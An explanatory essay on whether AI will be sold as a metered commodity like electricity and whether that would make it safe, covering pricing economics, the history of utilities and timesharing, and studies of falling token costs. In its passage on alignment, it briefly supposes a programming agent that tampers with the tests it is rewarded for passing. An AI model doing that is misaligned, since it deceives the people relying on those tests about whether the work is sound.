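# Will AI become a commodity sold like electricity, and would that make it safe?

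## What does it mean to say that AI will become a utility?

A utility is a widely needed service that customers draw from shared infrastructure, usually through a meter and often under regulation. Electricity and piped water are the standard cases. Some people who sell artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to become another. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke about this in March 2026 at an infrastructure summit that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington. He predicted that intelligence will become a utility, which customers will buy from OpenAI "on a meter" as they now buy power and water, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. The setting was friendly, since the interviewer sits on OpenAI's board, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out.

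Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, had used a different word, "commodity", a year earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that by DeepSeek's account matched one of OpenAI's best and that it had reportedly developed for a fraction of the budget. Shares in Microsoft and other technology companies fell. *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes his reply that as AI grew more efficient, its use would "skyrocket, turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of". Nadella was borrowing from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that a more efficient steam engine had raised England's consumption of coal.

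A commodity is a product whose suppliers are interchangeable to buyers, so they compete almost entirely on price. A utility may have only one supplier, and *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists weak competition among the typical features of the businesses that public utility law covers. Either word can make AI sound safe, because people don't worry that the power supply has plans of its own. If people will buy AI the way they buy electricity, perhaps it will be a tool that does what its buyer asks, and perhaps the disasters that many AI researchers fear are unlikely. Whether that follows depends partly on what an AI company's customers are buying.

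### What the customer buys

A developer makes a model by training a neural network, a program containing a huge quantity of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and whenever its output is wrong, an automatic procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model, largely by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman told the BlackRock audience that the finished product is "just a file of numbers".

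Running the model is a separate business. The supplier loads the file onto chips, feeds in a customer's request and returns the response, which engineers call inference. A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It produces its reply one token at a time, and every token, in the request or the reply, requires more arithmetic with the weights. The chip time and electricity a job uses therefore rise with the number of tokens, which makes the token a natural unit for billing. Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, a November 2025 interview, spoke of models that cost "dollars or cents per million tokens". The marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, is tiny next to the cost of training. It varies between questions, though, because newer models often generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning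 before they answer, so a hard problem can cost far more than an easy one on the same model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so this year's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, even if it doesn't change. Most developers of frontier models keep them closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Dozens of hosting companies can then offer the identical model, which is the closest AI comes to one power station replacing another. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

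The same model can also be used as a tool or as an agent. Tool AI answers a question or performs a bounded task on request, and leaves any further action to a person. Someone who asks it to translate a contract, for example, gets a translation and decides what to do with it. But a developer can surround the model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and that feeds the result of each action back in as the next input. The system is then an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps and choose its own actions along the way. The customer pays for tokens in both cases. Altman said at the summit that the tokens on the meter may come from models "running all the time in the background", and that a buyer may someday spend billions of dollars on tokens for a single problem.

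Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing its goals into it directly, and an output can score well without being what they wanted. For example, a programming agent that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. When a tool goes wrong in this way, it usually produces a bad answer that somebody can throw away, but an agent may act on the bad answer before anyone checks it.

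### Three properties in one word

Calling AI a utility can be a claim about billing, the market, or how the product behaves. The billing claim is only that sellers charge by the amount used, regardless of how many suppliers there are or how hard they compete. The market claim is that suppliers are interchangeable, so buyers do not care which one they use. The behaviour claim is that AI acts like a tool, doing a bounded task and leaving a person to decide what happens next.

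Electricity has all three properties. Households pay for it by the kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt-hour from one power station is as useful as one from another, and the current does nothing until someone flips a switch. Having all three in one familiar product makes the comparison with AI persuasive, but it can mislead because a product can have some of these properties without the others. A hammer, for example, is a plain tool and much like other hammers, but people don't pay for it each time they use it.

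Temporary workers are a more instructive case, because their labour is metered but they have aims of their own. An agency bills for them by the hour, and for routine jobs the client may not mind which agency sends them. They can still slack off, steal, organise a strike or quit, and the invoice doesn't show whether they are planning to.

Suppose several developers release open-weight agents that can all break into computer networks about equally well, and that any of them could shut down a hospital. The agents are interchangeable in the full economic sense, since a user has no reason to prefer one to another. Users who run them on their own machines don't pay a supplier by the token, so their use isn't metered.

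Altman and Nadella support different parts of the comparison with a utility. Altman is firm that AI will be sold by the meter, but less committed to the idea that suppliers will be interchangeable. Later in the spring of 2026, in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), he argued that large profit margins will be hard to sustain in AI because customers can switch so easily between rival coding products, and said that OpenAI could happily be a "forever low margin" business if it were big enough. At the BlackRock summit, however, he expected suppliers to keep differing in their infrastructure, in their training data and in how well their models fit into customers' work. A model that works in the background around the clock is also more like a temporary worker than a tool such as a kettle.

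Nadella comes nearer to endorsing the other two properties. In the interview with Patel, he called AI a "cognitive amplifier" and said, "I view it as a tool". He also described a setting in one of Microsoft's coding products that automatically picks a model for each job. If software can switch between models this way, he reasoned, then "the commodity there will be models", and a company that has done the hard work of building one may be "one copy away from that being commoditized". But he offered this as an argument one could make and added that time would tell, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the software and computing power that would gain in value if models became cheap. He also didn't use "tool" to mean something limited. In the same conversation, he described a control panel from which a programmer launches several companies' agents at once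 and watches them work in parallel. Calling AI a tool in this sense describes what it is for and leaves open how much it can do unsupervised.

### The argument, step by step

Few people set out the reassuring argument in full. Written down, it goes like this:

1. Interchangeable suppliers will sell AI capability, by the meter. (An economic claim.)
2. The models they sell this way will be limited tools. (A technical claim, which its supporters derive from the economic one.)
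3. Limited tools are easy to align. (A technical claim.)
4. So catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, is low. (The conclusion, which depends on claims of both kinds.)

Rao's 2026 essay *Commodity Intelligence* comes closest to defending the whole chain. Rao argues that language models learn mostly from widely shared, settled knowledge, so they are like portfolios of coal, gold and potatoes, which vary in grade but are fungible, meaning that one unit can stand in for another. On this account, people who expect a "general" intelligence of godlike scope have confused two senses of the word. The models' knowledge is general in that everyone can get it, like the general knowledge in a quiz, but that does not mean the models can do everything. Rao supports this with known weaknesses: models perform worse on matters outside their training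 data, as that data ages, and when developers train them on their own output with nothing new mixed in. Rao concludes that the most serious mistake is to neglect the remarkable systems that exist and worry about "ill-posed thought experiments that simply don't matter".

Rao is right that "general" has two senses, and the point counts against talk of omniscience. It is much weaker support for step 2. Rao grants that OpenAI's AI-generated proof of an 80-year-old mathematical problem may have been beyond human mathematicians, and explains that it rested on ideas the field had long since absorbed. But if a model can combine common knowledge into a result no specialist had reached, then drawing on common knowledge does not guarantee that a model's results will be modest. The same would hold for a model that combined published biology, or published facts about software, in ways nobody had tried.

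Whether a step is economic or technical determines what sort of evidence could settle it. Prices, profit margins and buyers' habits are evidence about step 1. Step 3 has to be tested by experiments on models, and another hundredfold fall in the price of tokens would not affect it. Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps, because a perfectly aligned tool still does what its user intends, and some users intend harm. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, fears that commodity AI would make this worse, since a customer refused by one company could go to another. Developers could also keep their most capable systems for themselves, even if step 1 were true of every model on the market.

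The argument's central difficulty is step 2, which draws a technical conclusion from an economic premise. AI could become a commodity and still be dangerous, because being a commodity depends on how similar suppliers' products are, not on what they can do. Let *a* and *b* be the capabilities of two suppliers' models at some task. Buyers will treat the models as interchangeable if the gap *a* − *b* is too small to matter to them. The models are dangerous if *a* and *b* are above some threshold *T*, such as the level at which a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If both models improve by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, but both may now be above *T*. Nor does a lack of close competitors make a product dangerous, since a company could hold an unbeatable lead in chess programs without endangering anybody.

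*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training. As chips and training methods improve, the same money buys more performance every year. This has two effects. The first, the access effect, is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect, is that every developer, including the biggest spenders, can train a better model on the same budget. Capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead, and the level that many suppliers can match keeps rising. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to follow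 the same path, appearing first in the models of the largest investors and then reaching everyone else.

Their model has an exception for tasks with a ceiling on performance, and this exception is the best argument for step 2. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left hardly anything to gain, so the leaders stalled and smaller developers caught up. In such cases, the ceiling both limits the product and makes suppliers interchangeable. But suppliers can also become interchangeable when no ceiling is near. Kannegieter describes two ways this could happen, with open models catching up with closed ones or rival firms matching each other's advances. Capability could keep rising in either case. The inference from "commodity" to "limited tool" is therefore reasonable for transcribing speech or reading forms. It is much weaker for finding flaws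 in software or doing scientific research, where a better model is still worth having and no comparable ceiling is in sight.

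## What turns a product into a commodity, and what happened with electricity and computing?

The reassuring argument starts from a forecast that interchangeable suppliers will sell AI by the amount used. For suppliers to be interchangeable, a market needs a common standard of quality, so that someone who orders a certain grade of wheat knows what will arrive, whichever farm grew it. Switching suppliers has to be cheap, because a buyer who would have to rebuild a factory to switch will accept a higher price. There must be enough suppliers that none can raise the price by withholding supply. And no supplier can have a lasting secret that makes its product better or cheaper to produce.

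The business writer Nicholas Carr looked instead at what stops a technology from becoming a commodity. According to Carr (2003), in *IT doesn't matter, part 2*, a company can gain an edge from a new technology as long as physical limits, intellectual property, high costs or a lack of standards keep others from using it. Around 1900, for example, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, close to one of the first big hydroelectric plants, but that location was worth much less once the grid reached everybody.

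### Why identical sellers end up selling at cost

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered two firms that sell the same product, have the same costs and face buyers who always choose the cheaper offer. If both charge more than marginal cost, either can win the whole market by cutting its price slightly, and the other can then do the same. They stop only at marginal cost, because below that every sale loses money. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and, surprisingly, two sellers are enough to push the price down that far.

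That is a problem for an industry whose product is expensive to develop and cheap to run. Suppose two AI companies each spend $1 billion a year on training and $1 per million tokens on running their models. Customers buy 1,000 trillion tokens a year whatever the price, half from each company, so each sells 500 million batches of a million tokens. At $1 per batch, each company takes in $500 million, spends all of it on running its model and has nothing left for training. To recover the $1 billion, it must charge another $2 per batch, for a total price of $3.

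| Price per million tokens | Yearly result for each of two companies sharing the market | Yearly result for one company serving the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | breaks even | earns $1 billion |
| $2 | loses $500 million | breaks even |
| $1 | loses $1 billion | loses $1 billion |

If the two models are identical, the $3 price won't last. A company that cut its price to $2.90 would win every customer and make $900 million, while its rival would sell nothing and lose the $1 billion it spent on training. The rival would do better to charge $2.80. Undercutting still makes sense below $2, where even a company with the whole market can't cover its costs, because the training money is already spent and any sale above $1 recovers some of it.

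Neither company can lose $1 billion a year forever, so one may quit. The survivor then spreads its training costs over twice as many tokens and can break even at $2. Economists call this a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve at a lower cost than two. But the survivor could charge more than $2, and a newcomer would have to spend $1 billion on training knowing that its arrival would restart the price war.

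Both companies can survive if their products differ. If one model is better at programming and the other at medical questions, customers won't switch to save a few cents, and prices can settle above $1. A shortage of chips has a similar effect, since a company that can't serve the whole market gains less by undercutting its rival.

A company might also pay for training out of a different business. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, sees Google doing this by using money from search and advertising to fund free AI products. A rival without a search engine has to use its investors' money to match that price. Alternatively, a government might pay for training, or give one company a protected market and set a price that covers its costs, as American governments did with electricity.

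### Electricity: identical units, one seller

When companies began selling electric power around 1880, their small coal-fired stations could send current only about a mile, so large factories had to generate their own power. In *The End of Corporate Computing*, first published in 2005, Carr (2015) counts 50,000 private generating plants in the United States in 1902, compared with 3,600 central stations. In 1907, factories still produced about 60 per cent of the country's electricity.

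Larger turbines then made central generation cheaper, and alternating current carried the power much further. In 1892 Samuel Insull, a former adviser to Thomas Edison, took over a Chicago company with three stations and 5,000 customers. He bought up small competitors, installed huge generators and pioneered metering with variable prices, which let him offer big users lower rates. Customers needed power at different times, so a large plant that served many of them stood idle less than a factory's own generator. By 1930 utilities produced 80 per cent of American electricity, and Insull's company had long been a giant monopoly.

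Electricity was therefore close to a perfect commodity as a product, but most customers had no choice of seller because only one company's wire reached the house. *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964) explains why such companies became public utilities. Their equipment was expensive, partly because nobody could store electricity, so the plant had to be big enough for the busiest hour. A second set of power lines down the same street would have been a waste. As fewer companies came to control the industry, the government grew afraid of private control over something so important and imposed restrictions.

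Power stations began competing to supply the same grid much later. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* (Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan, 2010) points out that this competition required legally separating generation from transmission and creating markets. People who expect AI suppliers to become as interchangeable as power stations are comparing them to a market that lawmakers had to create.

### The computing utility, and the machines that beat it

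People have compared computing to electricity for nearly as long as businesses have used computers. *As a Utility* (Lindh, 2016) traces the comparison to 1958, when the computer executive Bauer imagined that each large city would have one or more giant machines and that organisations would buy time on them as households buy power and water. Lindh argues that the comparison has been a way of playing down the stakes ever since, because it makes a new technology sound neutral and unobtrusive.

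The best-known version came from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In a 1961 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he predicted that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", with subscribers paying only for the capacity they used, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011). The technology behind this was timesharing, in which a large computer switched between many customers' programs so quickly that each seemed to have the computer to themselves.

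General Electric's management believed the company had 40 per cent of the timesharing market, and assumed that within a couple of decades an in-house computer would be as rare as a company-owned power plant, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. Investors bid up one young firm, University Computing, from $1.50 a share to $155 in three years. In the recession of 1970, customers cut their spending on computer services much as they cut business travel, and the firm's shares fell from a peak of $186 to $17, according to Campbell-Kelly (2009) in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service*.

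Timesharing recovered, but owning a computer was becoming easier. Between 1968 and 1972, ninety-one new companies brought out minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Telephone charges also made timesharing unprofitable for customers more than a hundred miles from the machine. The personal computer ended the business in about 1983 and 1984, as customers bought their own machines rather than switching to a cheaper utility. Timesharing cost $10 to $20 an hour and a regular user might spend $300 a month, so Campbell-Kelly reckons a personal computer paid for itself in well under a year. It also had no hourly charge, responded instantly and didn't need a telephone line.

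### Carr's argument and the return of the utility

By the early 2000s, communication had become cheap and office computing had become complicated, so renting made sense again. Carr published "IT Doesn't Matter" in the *Harvard Business Review* in May 2003. *IT doesn't matter, part 1* makes the central claim that a resource gives a company a lasting advantage only if it is scarce, and that information technology (IT) was no longer scarce.

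Carr thought that railways, the telegraph and electric power became commodities in the same way. At first only a few companies have the technology, and they profit from it. Investors then pour in money. *IT doesn't matter, part 3* reports that American utilities had 468 central power stations in 1889 and 4,364 in 1917. Prices fall, everyone adopts the same standards, and the technology becomes a cost that all companies pay and none can use to get ahead. Carr expected this to happen especially fast with computing, because software costs almost nothing to copy and hardware kept getting cheaper. *IT doesn't matter, part 4* reports that the processing power to run a million instructions per second cost $480 in 1978 and $4 in 1995.

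The computer industry hated Carr's argument in *IT Doesn't Matter*. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, called it "hogwash", and Craig Barrett, the head of Intel, objected that computing was critical to competitiveness. Carr agreed with Barrett but said this didn't refute his argument, because companies that needed computers to survive still gained no advantage over competitors that had them too. A commodity in Carr's sense can therefore transform an entire economy, so even if his argument applies to AI, it gives no reason to expect AI's effects to be modest.

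A better objection was that computing was still changing. Vandenbosch and Lyytinen replied in *Much ado about IT* (2004) that computing's potential for growth was unlike that of any earlier technology, and that it was far more versatile than railways or electricity. Carr nevertheless predicted in *The Big Switch* (2008) that companies would give up their own data centres, as factories had given up their generators for the electric grid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that the result would look much like a grid. In the 1890s, the rotary converter had let different kinds of generator feed one system, but they saw nothing comparable for a customer who wanted to combine or change cloud providers.

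Carr was right that computing would be rented and metered. In 2011 MIT Technology Review calculated that a department of 50 people could set up its own email server for about $3,250, while Microsoft's online service would cost $6,000 a year. The magazine still recommended the service, because owning a server also means paying for maintenance, security updates and cooling. Very large data centres also saved on labour, because one administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers there, compared with about 140 in a medium-sized centre.

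Brynjolfsson and colleagues were right that the providers would not be interchangeable. When Amazon first published figures for its cloud business, in 2015, it was bringing in $8 billion a year with a profit margin of 21 per cent, and Carr noted that Amazon would have lost money that quarter without it. Sellers in Bertrand's model don't earn margins like that. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominate the cloud, partly because moving a company's data and programs to another provider is slow and costly, so a slightly lower price elsewhere is not enough to make it switch. Greenberger guessed in 1964 that a private computing industry would have "one or two firms of giant proportions", which is close to the current three.

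### Where AI fits

AI shares electricity's cost structure. Developers spend heavily before the first sale, each further unit is cheap, and suppliers need enough chips for the busiest hour because they produce tokens on demand. This cost structure favours a few large suppliers. But one of the main reasons electricity became a set of local monopolies is that a single wire runs into each house, and this does not apply to AI because customers can reach every supplier through one internet connection.

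Electricity and AI are also sold in different kinds of units. A kilowatt-hour is the same from every plant and will be no better next year, but a token count measures only how much text a model handled, not whether any of it was useful. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and needs 4 million to fix a bug, while another costs $5 per million and needs only 1 million. The fix costs $8 with the first model and $5 with the second, even though the second model's tokens are more expensive. The first model's lower token price matters little if it can't find the bug at all.

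Constant improvement also changes what sellers can earn. A power station has decades to earn back its cost, while a frontier model may have only months before a better one appears, which is why the training bill in the example recurs every year. But improvement also lets a company escape the price war, because a company with a model that nobody can match can charge well above marginal cost until its rivals catch up. If it stopped training, it would save $1 billion but would soon be selling an old model against everyone else's old models for little more than the cost of running it. AI could therefore be a commodity at one level of capability and not at the level above.

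AI might not even be sold by the amount used, as electricity is. In the 1990s the online service CompuServe charged by the hour. Parekh, who followed the industry as an analyst, describes how it lost to America Online (AOL), which began offering unlimited use for $19.95 a month in December 1996. The average AOL member's time online rose from 7 hours a month to 23. AOL raised its price in 1998, explaining that every extra minute added to its costs. A company that sells unlimited AI has the same problem, which gets worse if its customers leave agents running all night.

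Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) predicts that open-weight models on people's own machines will replace rented AI, as personal computers replaced timesharing. This is plausible for routine work such as summarising documents, where a model that is good enough today will still be good enough next year. It is less convincing for work that needs the best available model or thousands of agents at once, which no desktop machine can run.

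The cloud is the closest match to AI so far. Frontier developers sell metered access to models in large data centres, and some of them also sell cloud computing. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. They found that the number of suppliers was growing fast and the leaders changed often, which is more competition than the cloud has had. But no single model was best for every use, so the market has many sellers but no standard product yet.

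## How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Competition pushes the price of a commodity down towards marginal cost, so people often take AI's falling prices as a sign that it is becoming one. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2025 Google was selling a far better model for $0.10, as Du points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Yet in December 2026, OpenAI's leading model cost more than four times as much per input token as its main model had a year earlier. Prices can fall by one measure and rise by another because "the price of AI" has at least three meanings.

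The price of a fixed capability is the least a buyer must pay for work that meets a given standard, such as a certain test score. The price of the best model is what its developer charges per million tokens. The cost of a task is what a customer pays in total to complete it, including for the model's reasoning and any failed attempts.

Suppose a company has a model check its accounts every month. In January it uses the best model on sale, which finds half the errors. By December a small model can also find half, and a new best model finds nearly all of them but reasons for much longer.

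| Model | Errors found | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in January | 50% | $10 | 1 million | $10 |
| Small model in December | 50% | $1 | 1 million | $1 |
| Best model in December | 90% | $10 | 3 million | $30 |

Finding half the errors now costs a tenth of what it did, but the price of the best model hasn't changed. If the company insists on using the best model, its monthly check now costs three times as much as before.

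### The price of a fixed score

The steepest estimates of falling prices come from the research group Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of models that could match an older model's test score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged across input and output. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on those questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the fastest drops were so recent that Epoch AI doubted they would all persist.

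These figures leave out the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) accounts for them by calculating what it cost to run each model through a whole test. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the cheapest supplier's token price, using prices collected from April 2024 to November 2025. The three tests were GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions; a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software.

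They then fitted an equation of this form to each test:

log(cost) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time

The equation compares models with the same score at different dates, and *c* gives the yearly change in cost. A value of −1.67, for example, means the cost falls 5.3-fold in a year, because *e* to the power of 1.67 is about 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues put the score on a stretched scale, on which a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 55. They focused on models that had a better score or a lower cost than anything before them, since a sensible buyer would ignore the rest.

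On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On the mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold. For fixing bugs, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but this rests on only 13 price records, and the confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50 per cent. High scores got cheaper much faster than low ones. The cost of the best GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the worst.

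Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar figure for the fall in cost, very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In a note to the article, Epoch AI accepts that its earlier estimate isn't ideal evidence because it ignored models that reason at length. In one of the article's examples, scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is a little over 5-fold a year.

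Even at these lower rates, new capabilities soon become affordable. If prices fall tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Benchmark scores may overstate how good the cheap models are, however. Developers can train a small model to imitate the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than others and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much as a large one and matches it on exam questions, but makes twice as many mistakes on a company's untidy records. The price of the work the company wants has then fallen by less than tenfold. Epoch AI also expects the fall in prices to slow at some point, because a model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer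 trains it.

### The rising cost of the best score

Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the cost of running the best available model through these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best score costs ten times more than before. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

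Some apparent technical progress may therefore come from spending more on each answer. To find out how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured the yearly rise in scores among the best-value models, first without controlling for the cost of the test and then with that cost held constant. On GPQA-Diamond, a score of 50 per cent would rise to about 79 per cent in a year at the first rate, but only to about 66 per cent at constant cost, roughly half as much progress on the stretched scale.

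The result is a correlation, and it varies with the test and the choice of models. Holding cost constant reduced the trend by less than a fifth on the mathematics and bug-fixing tests. It made no difference among the models that set a new record on GPQA-Diamond, although there were only seven of them. Higher spending clearly accompanied much of the progress on science questions, but it's hard to conclude more than that.

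### Cheap models and flagships

Du studied what sellers charge, without holding test scores constant. Du compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted models into three tiers by the price of a million input tokens: economy models below $0.50, mid-priced models from $0.50 to $5, and flagships above $5. For each tier, Du fitted a curve in which the price shrinks by the same proportion every year:

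*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × *e*^(−λ*t*)

The half-life, the time the price takes to halve, is ln 2 divided by λ. It was 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Flagship prices followed almost no trend.

A half-life of 1.10 years means that prices fall by about 47 per cent a year, whereas a 5-fold to 10-fold fall is a drop of 80 to 90 per cent. The rates differ because a cheap model in 2026 is much better than a cheap model in 2023, and Du's curves don't adjust for that improvement.

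The curves also fit the data poorly. Time explains 19 per cent of the variation in economy prices, 31 per cent in mid-tier prices and 3 per cent in flagship prices, and the tiers contain only 23, 25 and 12 records. More seriously, Du sorted the models by price and then measured how their prices changed. A developer that cuts its best model's price from $6 to $4 moves it out of the flagship tier, so the tier can never become cheap. OpenAI's GPT-4 line fell from $30 in March 2023 to $2 in April 2025. Du counts that fall in the middle tier, even though $30 is six times the tier's ceiling. If those models had counted as flagships, which GPT-4 certainly was when it came out, the flagship trend would have been very different.

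Du's best evidence of competition is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, the reasoning model it rivalled. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could have sold reasoning profitably at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. The price gap doesn't prove this, because DeepSeek may have built a model that was cheaper to run, or may have sold R1 at a loss. Later that month, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10. OpenAI had announced o3-mini before R1 appeared, so it wasn't simply a response, but buyers could now get that level of reasoning for far less than $15. OpenAI charged $10 for the stronger o3, released that spring.

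Du also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few companies dominate the market. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal companies score 5,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Du's index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months.

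Du had no sales figures, so these shares are estimates from indirect data. The four largest companies still had 81 per cent of the market. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for high concentration, but the American government's 2023 merger guidelines set that threshold at 1,800.

### What the leading models cost in late 2026

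Developers publish their prices, so it is easy to check whether flagship models have become cheaper since Du's study. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) lists the three main American suppliers' flagship prices in May 2026. The December prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Developer | May 2026, input / output per million tokens | December 2026, input / output per million tokens |
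|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $2 / $12 | Gemini 4 Carbon: $4 / $20 |

All three companies now charge more for their best model than they did in May, but the changes over a longer period are mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it charged $1.75 for input and $14 for output, according to TestingCatalog (2025), and $21 and $168 for a Pro version. Whether its top price has since risen or fallen depends on which version counts as the flagship. Anthropic's top price has nearly halved since October 2025, when it charged $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. Flagship prices still show no steady decline, as Du found.

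Not all cheap models have become cheaper either. In August 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. It halved that to $0.10 for the model's GPT-6 successor, Luna. At that point, GPT-6 Astra cost 100 times as much as Luna. But Google Cloud will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash in January 2027, from a promotional $0.75 to $1.50.

List prices per token are hard to compare over time because the amount of text in a token varies between models. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens than earlier ones, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. Fable 5.2's input price of $8 is therefore equivalent to about $10.40 in the old tokens, which makes the fall from Opus 4.1's $15 about 31 per cent rather than 47 per cent.

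OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, so a higher price per token need not mean a higher bill. Astra's output tokens cost $50 per million at its release, against $14 for GPT-5.2. If we ignore input costs, Astra would be cheaper for any job it could finish with less than 28 per cent of the tokens GPT-5.2 would use. That is plausible for a hard job that GPT-5.2 keeps failing, but much less so for a short summary.

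The price lists leave little doubt that developers sell AI by the meter. Like electricity tariffs, they offer lower rates to customers who can wait. OpenAI discounts GPT-6.2 Astra by 30 per cent for background jobs that can take up to two hours and by 40 per cent for those that can take up to eight. Its fastest service costs three times the standard rate, and will cost six times the standard rate from March 2027.

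### How much of the fall is competition?

Epoch AI took the price cuts of 2023 to 2025 as a sign of a more competitive market. Du dates the change to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price and DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14. A statistical test on Du's price records finds a break in the trend then, but only 16 of the records are from before that date.

But prices can also fall a long way without competition. Economists measure buyers' sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage by which sales drop when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is always 2, a monopolist makes the most money by charging twice its marginal cost. Suppose new chips and better software cut that cost from $5 to $0.50 per million tokens. The monopolist will lower its price from $10 to $1, a tenfold fall, and will still have half its revenue left after covering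 marginal costs.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate falling costs from shrinking profits, because competition between hosting companies should keep the prices of these models close to what they cost to run. The price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models, which leaves a factor of only about 1.2 for shrinking profit margins. The same comparison on the mathematics problems leaves a factor of 2.5. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 on both tests, and better algorithms for about 3. The margins of error are wide, but most of the fall in price on GPQA-Diamond seems to come from lower costs, which would have reduced prices even in a market with one seller.

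The case for commoditisation is strongest for capabilities that are no longer new. A buyer who needs only last year's level of performance can usually choose among several suppliers at a fraction of last year's price. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models in November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and medium cost were open-weight, while the highest-scoring models were closed.

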